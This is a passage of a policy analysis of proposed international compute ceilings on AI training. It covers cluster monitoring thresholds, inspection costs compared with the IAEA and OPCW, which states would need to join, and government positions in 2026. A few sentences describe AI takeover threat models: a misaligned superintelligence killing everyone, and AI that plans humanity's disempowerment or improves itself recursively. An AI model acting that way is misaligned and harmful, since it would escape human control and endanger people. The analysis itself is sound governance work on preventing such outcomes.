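Newer chips make the rule stricter than it sounds. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents and would have to go into a monitored facility. Many university departments and medium-sized companies could own one. Nobody seems to have counted the clusters the rule would cover, but if just one per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters averaging 50, there would be about 4,000.

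Finding the clusters would take time. MIRI's timetable starts with all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest have until the second year. But Article V of the draft, which contains the rule, gives governments only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster it covers. The longer timetable seems more realistic, and it would still bring most of the chips under monitoring quickly because a small number of large sites hold most of them.

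A higher ceiling would allow a more generous rule. If the aim is still to make a secret run take at least two years, the limit rises in proportion:

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost at MIRI's 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 10^25 | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^26 | 1,600 | $50 million |
| 10^27 | 16,000 | $500 million |

With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, most university departments could probably keep their chips, but inspectors would have to find clusters as small as 160 H100s. That is close to the size at which Scher and colleagues expect serious difficulty. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, every cluster that needed monitoring would be above the 10,000-chip satellite limit, and inspectors could largely ignore smaller ones. A treaty that also limited post-training to 10^23 FLOP couldn't set the monitoring threshold as high as 160 H100s,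 because that many chips can do 10^23 FLOP in about a week.

### Inspectors and budgets

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, follow very different inspection models. The IAEA returns to its sites regularly. In 2023 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites and spent more than 14,000 days in the field, or about 2.3 checks and 11 days per site, based on figures from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The totals for 2024 were similar, and the agency expects its workload to grow, according to the magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

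The OPCW instead inspects a sample of industrial sites. Its 2026 budget pays for 210 industry inspections, and states have declared roughly 5,000 sites, so the average site would be inspected once every 24 years. The number of inspections is due to return to 241 in 2027. *Agenda Item 13* (2025), by the Indian delegation to the OPCW, describes that as the normal figure before the pandemic.

The OPCW's budget decision (2025) allocates €33.2 million of a total €82.9 million to verification in 2026. Dividing the verification budget by the number of industry inspections gives €158,000 per inspection, which is too high because the money also pays for other work, such as checks on chemical weapons. The 2027 budget adds 31 inspections and about €960,000 for verification, or €31,000 per extra inspection. The cost of an inspection is probably between these two figures.

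The number of AI sites is harder to pin down. The estimates below count sites that could break the ceiling in 100 days, and each is partly a guess:

- For 10^27, the number is between five and 50 on Epoch's list, so 20 is a reasonable assumption.
- For 10^26, most of the 96 sites on the list are probably large enough. Epoch covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the estimate roughly doubles the list to 200.
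- For 10^25, Epoch's older cluster data suggested 190 to 380 sites in mid-2025. Allowing for growth since then, the estimate is 600.
- For 10^24, there is no direct count. In the 2023 survey, the number of data centres rose about fivefold for each tenfold reduction in size, which would give 3,000.

The table shows the cost of inspecting these sites as often as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, at the OPCW's cost per inspection. It assumes each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field. The last two columns show the cost of keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at every site around the clock. MIRI's draft doesn't specify that level of staffing, but it requires inspectors from both countries to be present to approve any run in the monitored band. Each post needs about five people to cover all shifts, at an assumed €200,000 per person a year.

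| Ceiling (FLOP) | Sites | Visits a year | Visiting inspectors | Cost of visits | Resident inspectors | Cost of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 320 | €210 million–1.1 billion | 30,000 | €6 billion |
| 10^25 | 600 | 1,400 | 65 | €43–220 million | 6,000 | €1.2 billion |
| 10^26 | 200 | 460 | 22 | €14–73 million | 2,000 | €400 million |
| 10^27 | 20 | 46 | 2 | €1–7 million | 200 | €40 million |

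By these estimates, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 30 times as much to inspect as a ceiling of 10^27. Regular visits would still be manageable, since the IAEA already makes more than twice as many. The inspectorate would also need analysts, technicians, managers, and people to track chips and search for hidden sites, so its total staff would be several times the number of visiting inspectors.

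Visits alone wouldn't be enough. With 2.3 visits a year at random times, an inspector has only about an even chance of arriving during a particular 100-day run. For a 20-day run in a small part of a much larger site, the chance falls to about one in eight. The IAEA fills similar gaps with equipment. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. The cameras average about one per site, but a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips would need far more.

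Resident inspectors would be expensive mainly relative to the chips at small sites. At €2 million a year, they would cost about 0.02 per cent of the price of 290,000 H100s, around 2 per cent of the price of 2,900, and more than a fifth of the price of 290. This is a good argument for MIRI's plan to move small clusters into shared buildings. If the chips from ten sites went into one, the inspectorate would need a tenth of the residents, and there would be fewer places where someone could do an unauthorised run.

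These sums are small compared with the industry's spending. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even €1.2 billion is only slightly more than a thousandth of that, so a small levy on chip sales could pay for resident inspectors at all 600 sites. Recruiting 6,000 people with the right technical skills would be harder, because the companies they would inspect also want to hire them.

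International agencies also have trouble collecting what their members owe. In its budget decision, the OPCW calls on 32 states to pay their arrears and says late payments have hurt its operations. Under MIRI's draft, only members of the Executive Council would pay, initially the United States and China. The agency would have fewer payments to collect, but either country could cause a crisis by withholding its share.

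Inspectors also need access. The IAEA stopped all its field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there. That June, the IAEA (2026) reported to its board that inspectors had just returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but to no other declared nuclear site in the country. A developer could start and finish a 100-day training run during a gap of about four months.

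## Would states accept a ceiling this broad?

Inspectors can work only in countries whose governments let them in, and so far no government seems to have publicly backed a training ceiling at either 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The higher ceiling would restrict most countries much less. According to public information, it would let every developer outside the United States do training runs at least 28 times larger than its largest so far. A 10^25 ceiling would need the consent of at least thirteen states, and developers in four of them have already trained models it would forbid.

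### Who would give up what

The table compares the two ceilings with the largest known training run from each country through the end of 2025, based on where the developer is headquartered.

| Country | Largest known run | FLOP | Largest new run under a 10^25 ceiling | Largest new run under a 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2% of the size | 2 times the size |
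| China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 28% | 28 times |
| France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% | 48 times |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | 91% | 91 times |
| Switzerland | Apertus | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 times | 160 times |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 times | 260 times |
| South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 times | 370 times |
| Japan | LLM-jp 172B | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 times | 450 times |

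American companies would lose the most. Under a 10^25 ceiling, they could train a new model with at most a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4, or about half of that used for GPT-4. The real cut is probably deeper, because the growth trend suggests that the largest run had reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, 250 times the ceiling. If so, even a 10^27 cap would force a cut of about 60 per cent, and supporters of a frontier-only cap may no longer be able to say that it merely stops growth.

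Both ceilings would erode the American lead in training compute. The largest known American run used about 14 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. A 10^25 ceiling would eliminate this lead for new runs immediately, while a 10^27 ceiling would let Chinese developers scale up their largest run 28-fold and American developers only twofold. Scher and colleagues list the loss of this lead as a drawback of their own proposal. They also expect costs to industry and financial markets, and warn that inspections could expose sensitive information.

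A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would stop at least four Chinese companies from repeating their largest training runs. The French company Mistral could not train another model as large as one it released in 2024, and would have to compete with larger American models that stayed on sale.

Switzerland, South Korea, Japan and other states with national model programmes could continue them at first, but not for long. If Japan's programme grew as fast as the frontier, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 months and 10^27 FLOP in nearly four years.

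### Thirteen governments instead of one or two

A state that can't reach the ceiling does little harm by staying out of the treaty. At the end of 2025, the organisations known to be capable of a 10^26 FLOP run were all American, with one possible Chinese exception, while those known to be capable of a 10^25 FLOP run were spread over 13 countries. Clusters due by the end of 2026 in India, Italy, Malaysia and Taiwan could raise that number to 17. Including Taiwan would be awkward because China opposes its joining treaties as a state.

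Suppose each capable state has a 95 per cent chance of joining, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them join is

0.95^2 ≈ 0.90 for two states, and 0.95^13 ≈ 0.51 for thirteen

Governments do influence one another, so the real difference could be smaller. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that wide support may not bring in every state a treaty needs. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified, but in 2025 the treaty was still not in force because it lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia.

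Negotiators can avoid that trap by having the treaty take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's AI chips. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a similar rule. It needed only eleven ratifications, provided that those states accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. This approach would work better for a high cap than for one near 10^25 FLOP. If members held 95 per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, the remaining chips could still perform hundreds of runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, but only three of 10^27.

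In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled agreements that no outside authority can enforce. He found that they tend either to attract few members or to achieve little more than their members would have achieved without them, because each state benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it joins. On this model, a 10^27 cap could attract many members because it would require almost nothing of most of them. A 10^25 ceiling would require a real sacrifice, so each government would have a reason to leave it to others.

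*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gives a reason why the usual logic might not apply. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would not want to cheat. The argument is strong at the frontier but weak near 10^25 FLOP, because a ministry that pays for a model the size of GPT-4 is unlikely to think it is risking its own destruction. Fear would therefore discourage cheating least in the range that only the low ceiling covers.

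### Do the smaller developers pose a risk?

French or Saudi officials could reasonably object that their companies' models are weaker than American ones already on sale. The objection has some merit if the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. At the end of 2025, the largest known training run had used more than twenty times as much compute as the largest by Mistral or Aramco.

The objection is weaker if the ceiling is meant to limit weapons uplift, because a small developer that releases its weights could add more to the risk than a large one that keeps them private and screens its users. But France could reply that this supports rules on safeguards and release instead of a limit on training compute, and that such rules would also apply to American companies.

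The level is also hard to defend by citing existing law. A commenter on MIRI's note about thresholds noted that MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far below the levels in European and Californian law, and predicted that critics would call it politically unacceptable. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their levels because they were politically feasible. MIRI agreed and said it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

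A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would be less exposed to this criticism because it matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But crossing that threshold only triggers duties, so European governments would have to explain why they were banning models they had previously allowed. That would be easier if a test had shown substantial uplift in the meantime.

Universities might object more to other parts of a treaty than to the ceiling. None had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, and the ceiling itself would add declarations and, near the limit, inspectors in shared computing centres. But MIRI's draft also restricts research on training methods, and Scher and colleagues would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and many of those people work in universities.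 A treaty with a cap of 10^27 FLOP would probably need similar restrictions, because better algorithms would undermine either cap.

### Could the United States and China bring the others in?

Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could sanction states that refused to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and denies AI chips to states that stay outside. The Montreal Protocol applied similar pressure by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, which removed much of the gain from staying out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

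The list of capable states makes the idea fairly plausible. Of the eleven besides the United States and China, eight are American military allies (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Spain). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have relied on American approval for their most advanced chips. The remaining state, Switzerland, is not an ally or so obviously dependent on the United States, but it buys its chips from the same companies.

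The United States has also persuaded allies to accept commercial losses before. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after American pressure, although their companies sold a great deal of it to China. But those restrictions targeted a rival. It would be harder to persuade France to restrain its own leading AI company under a treaty designed jointly with China.

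The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for two rival powers leading other states into an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together, and it has 191 parties. But France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but it did not stop the states that most wanted the weapons.

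A compute treaty could not take 22 years to bring in its last important members. Even if algorithmic progress is only threefold a year, sixteen H100s will be enough within four years to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states can often achieve deeper cooperation if the keenest begin and admit others later. This is difficult for AI because the two indispensable founders aren't the keenest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

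### Would one rule treat everyone equally?

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a device before 1967, and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members may use nuclear power, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. India has long refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. If a compute ceiling met the same objection, its supporters could answer that it would bind American and Chinese companies on the same terms as everyone else.

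That is true of new training runs, but it is just as true of a 10^27 cap. And most drafts let people keep using existing models, so the treaty would favor some states for what they had done before a certain date, as the NPT does. In mid-2025, 26 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP belonged to American companies. Under a 10^25 ceiling, those companies could keep selling access to those models, while a Korean or Indian company could never train a competitor of the same size.

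No publicly known model had passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025, so a cap at that level would have created no such group. By now it might protect a few unannounced models. The frontier-only cap is fairer on this point. Requiring companies to share their older models with other members could make the low ceiling fairer, but if they had to release the weights, the weapons risk would increase.

Some proposals also let a joint institution exceed the limit that applies to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for a multinational consortium that would develop all models above 10^24 FLOP. Smaller states might welcome a share in such a consortium, since few could afford to build a leading model alone. Their support would depend largely on who controlled it and who could use the results.

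The two versions of MIRI's treaty give smaller states very different amounts of influence. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council and decide whether to add others. The council is deliberately small so that it can change the rules quickly. In the If Anyone Builds It version, the council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and every party votes on overall policy and the budget. This version would probably appeal more to Japan or Brazil, but it would make thresholds harder to adjust, although the director-general could change them for thirty days in an emergency.

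### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol

With 193 parties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is even closer to universal than the NPT, and it covers thousands of ordinary factories. It is good evidence that governments will accept declarations and inspections across a large civilian industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence that states would accept monitoring of an industry than that they would accept a ban on what it makes. A plant that produces phosgene for plastics has to declare it and may be inspected, but it can keep selling phosgene. A 10^25 FLOP ceiling would forbid the commercial product itself. The convention resembles the rules for a monitored band much more than a ceiling.

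The Montreal Protocol successfully banned a commercial product, but the industry was small and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Scher puts the market for the banned chemicals at around $10 billion at the time and compares it with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion in 2025. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares an industry's market with a company's share value. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is a fairer measure. It is close to $1 trillion in 2026, which is still about 100 times the chemicals market before adjusting for inflation. A ceiling would not eliminate all of this spending, since companies also need chips to run existing models.

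Scher acknowledges other differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. People generally regard chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as dangerous, but many don't yet see AI that way. AI also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, so a treaty can't separate useful AI from dangerous AI as neatly as the NPT separates power stations from warheads. Scher uses the precedents only to show that states have regulated dangerous technologies before, and they support that limited claim.

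### Existing models, exemptions and staged entry

Letting people keep their existing models would greatly reduce the immediate loss. Hospitals, companies and ministries could go on using the AI they already have. Countries without a large model of their own could adapt an open one such as Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 41 billion tokens of new text:

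10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10

A government could use this to improve the model's command of a national language or teach it local law. It would be much less useful for keeping a model's general knowledge up to date over a decade. A government that wanted independence from American or Chinese developers would still be building on one of their models.

Exemptions help most with specialised systems, such as medical technology. Under the draft by If Anyone Builds It, each exemption would need approval from ten of the council's fifteen members if all of them vote, so six governments could block it. General-purpose national models are harder to accommodate. Many of the smaller AI programmes want to build them, but the ceiling is meant to prevent such models, and exempting each country's own model would leave little of the ceiling.

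The remaining option is to move in stages, as earlier arms-control agreements did. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to a full halt. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries about ten more years to comply. A similar delay would be hard to reconcile with the weapons argument, because for ten years developers in those countries could train models that the ceiling forbade elsewhere.

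States could instead start with a frontier-only cap and lower it later. Few governments would need to take part at first, and inspectorates would have time to hire staff. But if a 10^27 cap took effect in January 2027 and the lower ceiling followed two years later, the delay would add nearly ninety models that people could keep using, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The number of companies and governments with something to lose from the lower ceiling would also grow.

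### Where governments stood in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious American bill on the subject. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place. The summary gives no compute threshold, and the bill's provisions mainly concern frontier AI.

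The bill also covers less capable systems, because it would outlaw any system with even one of a list of "precursor" traits. One trait, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), is the ability to provide uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Depending on how courts read the bill, this trait could cover the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP whose developers couldn't rule out uplift, and perhaps smaller ones.

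Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, argues that Sanders's bill would outlaw models already in use. One of the traits that bring a system under the ban is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors attribute to today's models in their press release. The bill also forbids possessing or deploying such a system. If Reason's reading is right, the bill's treatment of existing models is harsher than that of the treaty drafts that spare them.

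In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that it should be a priority for the next Congress and might even win Republican votes. Such a ban would mostly affect the leading companies and would leave a developer like Mistral alone. Casar's remark suggests that a supporter of the broad approach thinks a narrower bill would be easier to pass. This is only slight evidence, because he has not abandoned the broad bill and pointed back to it when the interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work.

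Even the narrower proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill to ban artificial superintelligence, faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026). President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and that month he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also described AI as a race that the United States was winning. His administration would presumably resist a 10^25 ceiling more strongly than a 10^27 cap, since the lower figure would require American companies to give up far more.

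Some company leaders have moved the other way. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow how quickly they improve their models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. But slowing progress at the frontier is very different from going back to half of GPT-4's training compute.

China's foreign ministry responded coolly. In *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, a spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open and inclusive development. A day later the same spokesperson was more cooperative. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He wanted the United Nations to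 be the main channel and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

Neither statement mentions a limit on training. The preference for the United Nations fits poorly with both a treaty run by two countries and Trump's hostility to global control. This disagreement would be a bigger obstacle to a 10^25 ceiling than to a 10^27 one, because the lower ceiling needs many more governments and therefore some forum that all of them accept.

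The two countries have agreed on something much smaller. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Before another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to keep competing. These measures resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan and would be useful under either ceiling, but they don't commit anyone to limiting a training run. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has called for the next step, an agreement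 with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Smaller AI powers seem to have said little in public about compute ceilings. Several, including Britain, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, have set up institutes to test models, so they take some of the risks seriously. But in November 2023, during negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding requirements on general-purpose models, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. Those requirements were far lighter than a ban. The three countries' views may have changed since, but a 10^25 ceiling would need the consent of at least two of them.

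Public opinion is more favourable to limits, at least in the United States. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either altogether or until someone proves it safe and controllable. But both the statement and the poll question were about superhuman AI, and people who would forbid that might still see no reason to stop a Swiss university from training a model with half of GPT-4's compute.
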